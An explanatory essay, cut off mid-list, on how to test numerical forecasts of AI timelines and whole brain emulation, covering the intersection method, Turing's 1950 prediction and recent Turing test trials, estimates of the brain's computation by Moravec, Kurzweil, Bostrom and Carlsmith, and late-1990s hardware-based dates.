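# How to evaluate quantitative forecasts of AI timelines and mind uploading

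## What makes a numerical forecast testable

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, given as a single date or a probability for each date. Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though each forecaster defines it differently. Related forecasts concern whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes this as scanning a particular brain in detail, then building a software model that behaves essentially as the original did. The model has to reproduce the brain's internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail, not just its outward behaviour. "Uploading" is the everyday word for emulating a particular person. It refers to a technical goal and doesn't settle whether the copy would be that person.

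Both kinds of forecast depend on estimates of how much computing a mind takes and when that much will be affordable. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations done per second. The total computation used to train an AI model is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine or a brain in FLOP/s. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Older forecasts, especially those of the roboticist Hans Moravec, use MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Conversions between MIPS and FLOP/s are rough because an instruction may do no arithmetic. Estimates in this field often differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

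### The parts of a forecast

The claim that computers will soon match the human brain is untestable because no outcome would prove it wrong. A testable version needs a quantity, since a computer might match a brain in memory, in operations per second or in conversation. It also needs a threshold on that quantity, a date and a probability. The probability matters because a forecaster who was 55% sure should be judged differently from one who was 99% sure once the date has passed. The forecaster must also state any assumption the forecast depends on. Finally, the forecast needs resolution criteria, a written rule agreed beforehand for deciding whether the event has happened.

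In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) ran 100,000 random scenarios and estimated a 50% chance of whole brain emulation before 2064, on the condition that it ever arrives. If emulation turns out to be impossible, the condition fails and the forecast is void, not wrong. Reaching 2064 without an emulation wouldn't refute the forecast either, because it puts half the probability after that date. The tails are easier to test. The model gives emulation only a 2.4% chance before 2040, so a working emulation in 2035 would count heavily against it. A single event can settle very little about the 50% figure itself. Judging such numbers requires many forecasts and a scoring rule, a formula that grades probabilities against what happened.

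Following the writer Nick Szabo, Sandberg and Bostrom also ask the designers of technologies that exist only on paper to list the assumptions nobody has yet tested in a laboratory, and to propose experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. This is probably the more useful kind of test for emulation, because it can start now.

### Requirement, supply and outcome

Numerical forecasts in this field usually combine three claims. A requirement claim gives how much of something a mind needs, such as 10^14 operations per second. A supply claim gives how much will be available by some date. An outcome claim is a prediction of what will then happen, such as a machine holding a conversation or an emulated brain running.

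A forecast can be right about the brain's computing power and the growth of hardware but wrong that enough hardware will produce intelligence. In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, Gray (1999), a computer scientist at Microsoft, estimated that the brain performs about 100 trillion operations per second, some thirty times as many as the largest computers of the day. On that count, he joked, intelligence should start showing up in supercomputers "any day now". He also reported that computer performance had doubled every year since 1985, a pace that would close a thirtyfold gap in about five years. No supercomputer had become intelligent by 2004, and Gray had not expected one to. He took the near-parity as a sign that the field was missing something fundamental. But the outcome doesn't show which claim was wrong. The brain may perform more than 100 trillion operations per second, or the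 estimate may be right and nobody had the right program.

Sandberg's model makes separate claims about four things that must all be in place before emulation arrives: enough computing power, a project with the budget to buy it, a scanner that can capture a whole brain at the necessary resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Computing power arrives last in 56% of his scenarios, neuroscience in 35%, and scanning in 8%. A forecast based only on computing would therefore give too early a date in more than two out of five scenarios. Sandberg warns that the percentages depend heavily on the model, whose inputs are largely his own guesses.

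### The intersection method

The most common way to get a date from these claims is to plot the rising supply as a curve and the requirement as a horizontal line, then find where they cross. Sandberg credits the philosopher Toby Ord with suggesting this method for estimating the earliest possible date of brain emulation.

The algebra is short. Let S be today's supply and g the factor by which it grows each year, so that after t years the supply is S × g^t. If the requirement is R, the two meet when S × g^t = R, which gives

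t = log10(R/S) / log10(g).

Now suppose the true requirement is k times larger than the estimate. Put kR in place of R, and the new date is later than the old one by

error in years = log10(k) / log10(g).

Today's supply and the original date have dropped out, so the result depends only on the size of the mistake and the growth rate. If k is less than one, the result is negative and the true date is earlier.

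| Yearly growth in supply | Requirement wrong by 10x | Requirement wrong by 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5.7 years | 17.0 years |
| 3.6x | 1.8 years | 5.4 years |
| 10.7x | 1.0 year | 2.9 years |

The faster the supply of computing power grows, the less an error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast date. If supply grows 3.6x a year, two people whose estimates of the brain's computing requirement differ by a factor of a thousand can still name dates within six years of each other. Growth also determines how much differences in budget matter. Sandberg's project budgets range from a million to a billion dollars, also a factor of a thousand, and at 1.5x a year the richest project gets its hardware 17 years before the poorest.

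The rule assumes a steady g, but Gray's figures for computing per dollar show a doubling every seven years before the transistor, every 2.3 years in the following decades and every year after 1985. A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the forecast by 23 years at the first of those rates and by a little over three at the last. An error in g itself lengthens or shortens the entire wait. A gap of six orders of magnitude takes 34 years to close at 1.5x a year and 20 years at 2x.

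Computing power may also level off before it reaches the required level, in which case there is no arrival date. Sandberg allows for this by fitting an S-shaped curve to past computing data, and in 20% of his scenarios the hardware never becomes good enough. When he used an older data set, that share rose to 51%, but the median date moved only from 2064 to 2059. The median covers only the scenarios that succeed, so it can move earlier even when the chance of never succeeding rises.

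### Turing's forecast of 1950

Alan Turing made one of the earliest forecasts of this kind, and enough time has passed to score it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

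Turing's forecast has most of the parts of a testable forecast, but it lacks a probability. The 70% is the threshold for the machine's success in the game, and Turing never put a number on his own confidence. The resolution criteria are also incomplete, because he did not say who counts as an average interrogator or how many games to play. His companion forecast, that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", has no resolution criteria.

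Turing's storage figure of 10^9 is in bits, or about 125 megabytes, because he defines storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in. He acknowledged that his grounds for the figure were loose. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He inclined to the lower end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of that capacity. For scale, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits. He thought that speed would probably not need to increase, because parts of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

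The Manchester computer Turing was using held about 165,000 bits, so reaching 10^9 bits in fifty years required growth of only 19% a year. He thought programming would be the hard part. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded none of their work. He hoped for a quicker method, and suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it.

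The hardware part of Turing's forecast came true on time. Personal computers with 128 megabytes of memory became common around the turn of the millennium, according to *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009). In 1999, Gray called Turing's technology forecast "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic".

The capability half of Turing's forecast failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that by 2000 entrants to the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, had come nowhere near Turing's standard, and that fairly simple questions exposed them all. A careless scorer could still have declared success, because a program called PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991 and Eugene Goostman fooled 33% in 2014, above the 30% that Turing's wording implies. *The Turing Test* dismisses both results because the trials were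 too small to show much about an average interrogator. That seems right, but Turing's forecast set no minimum number of games, so the judgement was made only afterwards.

### The tests of 2023 to 2026

Larger trials came with large language models. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, first used a two-party version of the Turing test, in which the interrogator talks to one hidden partner and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best prompt, to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a controlled repeat, reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

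Turing's original game has three players, which probably makes it harder for the machine than a two-player version, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. Jones and Bergen ran the three-player game and registered their hypotheses in advance. They reported the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and in the peer-reviewed *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes and then had to pick the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

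OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two different prompts. The plain prompt told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave some background. The persona prompt also told them to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers added GPT-4o with the plain prompt and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human.

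| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 far surpassed Turing's threshold. Interrogators identified the human correctly in only 27% of games, and Turing had allowed up to 70%. Interrogators still lost most games against GPT-5 and LLaMa in a follow-up with longer, 15-minute conversations. The newer GPT-5 won 59% of games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%.

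So a machine can do what Turing described, about 25 years after he expected it, or slightly less if one accepts the two-party results. Much else depends on details he left open. With the plain prompt, both models clear his 30% threshold among Prolific workers but miss it among undergraduates, so the verdict depends on who counts as an "average interrogator". Nobody in these studies recruited expert interrogators or paid people extra for correct answers. The threshold also looks low, because ELIZA, a program small enough for 1960s computers, came within three points of it in the Prolific group.

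The experiment was poorly suited to determining whether the winning machines are intelligent, because interrogators mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

People most often forget to score the forecast's storage requirement. The "405B" in LLaMa's name stands for 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At 16 bits each, a common format, they fill about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. No machine of the size he named has passed a trial like this one, but that doesn't prove him wrong, since a much smaller program might exist that nobody has found. Putting the factor of 6,500 into the error rule, with growth of 1.5x a year, gives a delay of 22 years, close to the one observed. Some of that agreement must be luck, because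 nobody in 2000 knew how to build such a model, however much memory they had.

Scholars also disagree about what counts as passing. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, notes that some treat the 70% and the five minutes as rules of the test, while others treat them only as a prediction about progress and require the machine to do better than chance. A third group starts from the game Turing used to introduce his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asks whether the machine fools interrogators as often as the man does. Gray thought that judges in that game were right about 70% of the time, which would make the first and third standards agree, but he cites no data.

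The choice of test affects the verdict on a second forecast by Turing. Proudfoot reports that in 1952 Turing said a machine would need at least 100 years to pass the unrestricted test, which has no fixed time limit. Someone who insists on hours of questioning can consider this forecast still open. But if a 50% win rate in conversations of five or fifteen minutes is enough, Turing's 1950 forecast was about 25 years too optimistic and his 1952 forecast was at least 27 years too pessimistic.

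## How much computation a human brain performs

Turing measured the size of his machine by its memory and thought that computers were already fast enough. Most later forecasters have instead looked for the number of operations per second that a brain's abilities require, because that number is the horizontal line in the intersection method. Published estimates run from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies AI forecasts. Part of that spread comes from ignorance about the brain, but much of it arises because people are answering different questions.

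### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec began with a piece of the nervous system whose job engineers had already learned to program. The retina, the thin sheet of cells at the back of the eye, processes an image before passing it to the brain. About a million nerve fibres carry the results, each reporting on its own small patch of the scene. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, treats each report as the detection of an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make a comparable detection, and the retina seems to get through about ten images a second. That gives

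1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The scaling step is the less certain part of this estimate. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second. He later preferred to scale by size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg preferred the neuron count, arguing that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to compare fairly by volume. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the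 alternatives. Moravec used a retina weight of 0.02 grams, but the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates 0.4 grams, which would cut the ratio by weight from 75,000 to about 4,000. Scaling by the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, gives a ratio between 100,000 and a million. Depending on the ratio used, Moravec's figure for the retina implies that the brain performs between 10^12 and 10^15 operations per second.

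The retina also does more than Moravec counted. It anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks to predict how individual retinal cells respond to natural images. Carlsmith estimates that these networks use about 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, compared with the 1,000 operations Moravec allowed. Scaling this up to the whole brain in the same ways gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

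That gap is hard to interpret. Much of a network's computation is shared among the cells it predicts, so one network needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell in a typical experiment with a handful of cells, but about 10^7 if it covers 2,500. It's unclear how the computation would grow for a whole retina. The networks' task is also harder, because they must predict the retina's actual electrical signals, whereas Moravec's estimate was only for detecting edges and movement.

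### Counting signals at synapses

The other common approach counts the brain's working parts, regardless of what any region does. Neurons signal with short electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. If each arrival counts as one operation, the brain's speed in operations per second is the number of neurons, times the synapses per neuron, times the spikes each neuron fires per second.

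Carlsmith quotes a version that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

Bostrom had made a similar calculation in 1998:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17.

He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. The 5 bits were a guess at how much information a signal carries, so his total measures information flow, which he converted to operations by counting each bit as one. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle used the brain's energy consumption to estimate about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second.

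The next table changes one input at a time in Kurzweil's product and holds the others fixed. The alternative values come from Carlsmith's review, except for the 1,000 operations per signal, which Kurzweil allowed for in a 2005 upper estimate.

| Input changed | Kurzweil's value | Alternative | New total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| Connections per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2 × 10^17 |
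| Signals per second | 200 | 0.1 to 1 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 100 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^19 |

The estimate depends far more on the firing rate than on the number of neurons, and Kurzweil's figure for the rate is almost certainly too high. In 2005 he derived much the same rate from the roughly five milliseconds a neuron takes to reset, but that gives only the maximum rate at which it could fire. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of even 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated an average of 0.16 for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Direct recordings may give too high an average because they tend to pick out the most active cells.

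With a realistic firing rate, most of the remaining uncertainty is in the number of operations per signal. Counting signals may itself be the wrong approach, because some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With millisecond steps and one operation per update, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections would need 10^17 operations per second, and a more detailed model would need more. Better counts of cells and spikes won't settle how many operations are needed, because that depends on how much of a neuron's internal activity a model has to include.

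### Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked what the brain can tell us about how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right software. Studying the brain this way can't rule out that fewer would also be enough. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying the only bridge in town. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but 50,000 might be too.

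Carlsmith considers four methods and relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals that pass between cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving perhaps 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so together they receive between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes a second. A simple model uses one FLOP per spike to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP per spike, which leaves a margin above the 40 FLOP that Sarpeshkar allows for modelling how a spike's effect changes over time. The resulting estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

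The model must also compute when each neuron fires. A very simple rule, applied a hundred times a second, takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how charged particles flow through a neuron's membrane, take about a million. For 10^11 neurons, that again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Learning, which changes the strength of synapses, might add up to another 100 FLOP per spike, although the most common training methods for artificial networks only roughly double the computation needed to run the network. Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other signals would add much, because many chemical messengers spread slowly and act on whole groups of cells at once, and the brain's non-neuronal cells use little energy.

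The ranges match suspiciously well because, as he explains, he did not estimate each part independently. He started from one FLOP per spike and then considered how much extra complexity up to 100 times as many FLOPs would cover.

Moravec's functional method estimates the whole brain's computation by scaling up from the computation a machine uses to do the work of one part. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, for reasons that come up again below in the discussion of modern AI systems.

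The limit method uses physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of energy, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which would pay for at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

An ordinary FLOP erases at least one bit, so a conventional computer using as much power as the brain could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^21 with 8-bit numbers. This doesn't strictly limit how many FLOP/s it would take to match the brain, because a physical system can in principle carry out long computations while erasing very little. Several of the experts Carlsmith asked still thought it likely that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP/s than the number of bits the brain erases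 each second. One thought that some of the brain's processes might come close to avoiding erasure.

The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how fast it moves information. AI Impacts measures this speed in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is how quickly a computer can follow links through a large network. It puts the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. In a small sample of computers, each trillion FLOP/s corresponded to about 1.7 billion TEPS. If brains had a similar ratio, they would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

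This gives the synapse counts little independent support. Carlsmith also quotes AI Impacts' estimates of the number of synapses, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, and of the average firing rate, 0.1 to 2 a second. Multiplying them gives exactly the range of TEPS. So the brain's half of the comparison appears to be another count of spikes arriving at synapses, and the only new information is the conversion, which amounts to nearly 600 FLOP per spike. That ratio comes from how engineers balanced calculation and communication in a few computers, and AI Impacts has not investigated whether the balance is similar in brains.

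Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. These are his subjective probabilities. He warns that the people he interviewed weren't a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates.

The mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 spans a factor of 10,000. By the error rule given earlier, moving from one end of the range to the other shifts a forecast date by 23 years if computing supply grows 1.5x a year, and by seven years if it grows 3.6x a year.

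### How complicated is one neuron?

The models that need the least computation treat a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branching fibres that can combine signals before they reach the cell body. Dendrites can also produce their own spikes, and in one set of recordings from living animals they did so five to ten times as often as the cell body.

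The most striking evidence Carlsmith discusses that a neuron's behavior takes a lot of computation to reproduce is a 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues. They fed random inputs to a very detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, a type of neuron found in the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. Only a large network did this well, with seven layers of 128 channels each, and it captured about 95% of the variation in the cell's voltage. When the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

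Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about ten million multiplications, each with an addition, for every millisecond of the neuron's activity. That comes to 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 for a brain of 10^11 neurons. This is 100,000 times Kurzweil's total and slightly above the level that Carlsmith considers less than 10% likely.

There are good reasons not to take 2 × 10^21 as the brain's requirement. Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network than theirs could probably imitate the cell, and they demanded a precision that the brain may not need. Other researchers, using different simulated cells and different measures of success, found that much simpler models worked well. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues accounted for 94% of the variation in a simulated pyramidal cell's response with a two-layer network, and 82% with one layer. In 2018 Ujfalussy and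 colleagues predicted a simulated neuron's voltage with over 90% accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying a single nonlinear step, meaning one whose output isn't proportional to its input. A system can also be hard to predict without being good at computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a more general reason to expect modest compute requirements. Dendrites branch like a tree, so a neuron can't have more places where branches combine signals than it has inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and each nonlinear step takes ten. A simple neuron needs 1,010 FLOP to process its inputs once. If the inputs first pass through ten branches, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with as many branches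 as inputs, the total rises about elevenfold.

This calculation starts from a model that processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate is much lower because it counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each active once a second, receives about one spike per millisecond. If the model also had to recalculate 100 dendritic branches every millisecond, the computation required could easily rise a hundredfold. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty in how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires, and that seems fair.

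### What each number measures

The estimates so far don't all describe the same quantity, and even their units differ.

| Source | Figure per second | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 instructions | The smallest computer that could mimic human behaviour |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 calculations | The brain's connections all working at full speed |
| Bostrom | 10^17 operations | The information crossing all synapses at a high firing rate |
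| Carlsmith, mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP | A model of the brain's signals detailed enough to do its tasks |
| AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP | A typical computer with the brain's message traffic |
| Carlsmith, physical limit | 7 × 10^21 FLOP | The most an ordinary computer could do on 20 watts |

Forecasting when a machine could do a person's job requires an estimate of the least computation that would perform the job's tasks. Emulating a particular brain requires copying its mechanism, and the computation needed rises steeply with the level of detail, up to 10^43 FLOP/s in Sandberg and Bostrom's figures if single molecules matter. The physical limit rules out some very high estimates but doesn't show which of the others is likely.

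Confusing the mechanism with the task can lead to huge errors. Carlsmith imagines applying the mechanistic method to a V100, an Nvidia graphics chip, without understanding how it works. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and ticks about 10^9 times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the 10^14 or so that the chip actually performs. Estimates based on synapses could be too high for the same reason if the brain uses thousands of unreliable cells to represent a few quantities. There is some evidence that it does, since the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons seems to vary along only about ten independent dimensions. Choosing the wrong level of detail can also make an estimate too low, if the omitted parts matter. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger.

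That so many estimates fall between 10^13 and 10^17 is only weak evidence that they are right, because Kurzweil, Bostrom and several others multiplied the same few quantities. As Carlsmith points out, if that approach is wrong, none of their estimates is a good guide.

### What could refute an estimate

Some of the inputs can be measured, and measurements have already shown that Kurzweil's firing rate is too high. His total of 2 × 10^16 is still within Carlsmith's range. An overestimate of the firing rate can offset an underestimate of the operations per signal, which Kurzweil put at one.

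The totals themselves are harder to test, and it is easier to refute a claim that some amount of computation is necessary than a claim that it is enough. If someone claims a machine needs at least 10^17 FLOP/s to match a person, a single machine that did so with 10^15 would prove them wrong. But no number of failures at 10^15 would disprove the claim that 10^15 is enough, because the right program may be missing. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. This failure is weak evidence about the FLOP/s required, because computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

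Evidence for a higher requirement therefore has to come mostly from neuroscience. One good experiment, proposed by Beniaguev and colleagues, would be to try to teach a single living pyramidal neuron a task that their seven-layer network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned it, that would be strong evidence against simple models of neurons. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that it could. A failure would be less informative, because the teaching method might be at fault.

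### AI systems as an upper bound

AI can provide evidence for a lower requirement. If a machine does the job of a brain region with C FLOP/s, and that region makes up a fraction f of the brain, the whole brain's work should need no more than about C / f FLOP/s. It could need less, because the machine might not use the most efficient method.

Carlsmith applies this approach to vision. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. Its five highest-ranked categories include the right one about 95% of the time, which is roughly human level. People can recognise about ten images a second, so classifying images at that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the classifier did everything the visual cortex does, the whole brain would need at most 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, less than any estimate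 in the table above.

Object-recognition networks don't do everything the visual cortex does. Vision also involves depth, movement and prediction, and in mice the neurons of the visual cortex respond to what the animal is doing as well as what it sees. Even at recognising objects, the networks of the time were weaker than their usual scores suggested. Their performance fell by 40 to 45% when researchers tested them on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove familiar clues.

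Carlsmith corrects for this by guessing what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes to classifying images and how many times more computation a classifier would need to do it as well as people. A share of 10% and a factor of 10 give 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A share of 1% and a factor of 100 give 10^15 to 10^16, and a share of 0.3% and a factor of 1,000 give 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. He admits that these inputs are "very made-up", yet they account for the differences between the three ranges, which are all based on the same classifier. He also worries that the share may not have a true value at all, and compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

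Estimates based on language have the same problem. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler took Google's translation system, which needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence a second, assumed that translation occupies 1% of the brain, and estimated 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The systems in the Turing test trials described earlier can do far more than translate. One of them, LLaMa-3.1-405B, performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 405 billion parameters to write a token, or fragment of a word, which is about 8 × 10^11 FLOP. At ten tokens a second, faster than anyone types, it uses about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

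So less than 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to pass for human in 56% of five-minute text conversations. This is an upper bound only for that task. If holding such a conversation takes 1% of the brain's capacity, scaling up gives 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, close to Carlsmith's 10^15. If it takes 0.1%, the result is 8 × 10^15. There is little evidence for either percentage. The model can reproduce more facts than any of the people it was competing against, but it can't see or move, and its parameters don't change during a conversation. At 16 bits per parameter, a machine running a single conversation also has to read about 800 gigabytes from memory for every token. Carlsmith deliberately left memory out of his estimate, and warns that a computer with enough FLOP/s could still have too little memory to match the brain.

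OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for them with any confidence. FLOP/s is also a less natural unit for newer models, because many write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that works for an hour at 10^13 FLOP/s performs as many operations as a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in 36 seconds. A claim that some number of FLOP/s matches a person therefore needs to specify a time limit as well as a task.

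## Forecast dates drawn from falling computer prices

In the late 1990s, Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil applied the intersection method to the growing speed and falling price of computers. Each gave one date for the hardware and another, usually later, for machines that would match or outdo people. The hardware date depends heavily on the budget. Kurzweil estimated that supercomputers were 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as personal computers, which is a gap of 10 to 13 years if speed doubles every year.

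### The forecasts

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS. The largest supercomputers were then within a factor of 100 of that, and he expected supercomputers to pass it within a decade. But he saw no reason to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so he focused on when the same power would cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would match the brain before 2030.

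Moravec's 1998 forecast left some room for delay. AI programs then ran on about 500 MIPS, so computing power had to double 17.6 more times to meet his requirement. That would take until 2015 or 2016 at one doubling a year, or until 2024 at one every 18 months. In 1988, he had put the requirement at 10^13 operations per second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. By 1998 his requirement had risen tenfold, but the date for home computers had barely moved, partly because computers were improving faster.

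Moravec compared the growing abilities of computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. The water had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. The highest peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected to be covered within half a century, or by about 2048.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the hardware trend but gave no requirement, growth rate or budget of his own. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's earlier estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor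 of a thousand of the brain's power, and another thought they might be ten orders of magnitude short. If the second minority was right, Vinge expected hardware growth to level off in the early 2000s. Growth did not level off then, and 2030 has not yet passed.

Kurzweil's 1999 forecast began with $2,000 worth of neural-network chips, which could do about 2 billion connection calculations per second in 1997. Doubling that every year for 23 years gives 1.7 × 10^16, close to the 2 × 10^16 he thought the brain needed, so he chose 2020. He gave this date for a $1,000 computer, although at his growth rate halving the price should have added a year. He gave 2025 for an ordinary personal computer doing general-purpose work.

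In 2005 Kurzweil lowered the requirement to 10^16 and gave several dates for meeting it. His chart of past computers pointed to 2025, and a formula in his appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives 2023. He settled on about 2020, arguing that specialised chips and idle computers on the internet would bring the date forward. He expected the software to take about a decade longer. According to the publisher's note to *The Singularity is Nearer*, his forecast of human-level intelligence by 2029 dates from these two earlier books.

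Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, comes from a different calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. He put the combined speed of all living human brains at 10^26 calculations per second. He expected the world to build about that much computing power each year by the early 2030s, and a billion times as much by the mid-2040s. This forecasts hardware production and doesn't measure what the machines will be able to do.

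### Bostrom's calculation and the TOP500 lists

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He took Moravec's 10^14 as the lower requirement and his own 10^17 as the upper one. Counted in doublings, the gaps to close were:

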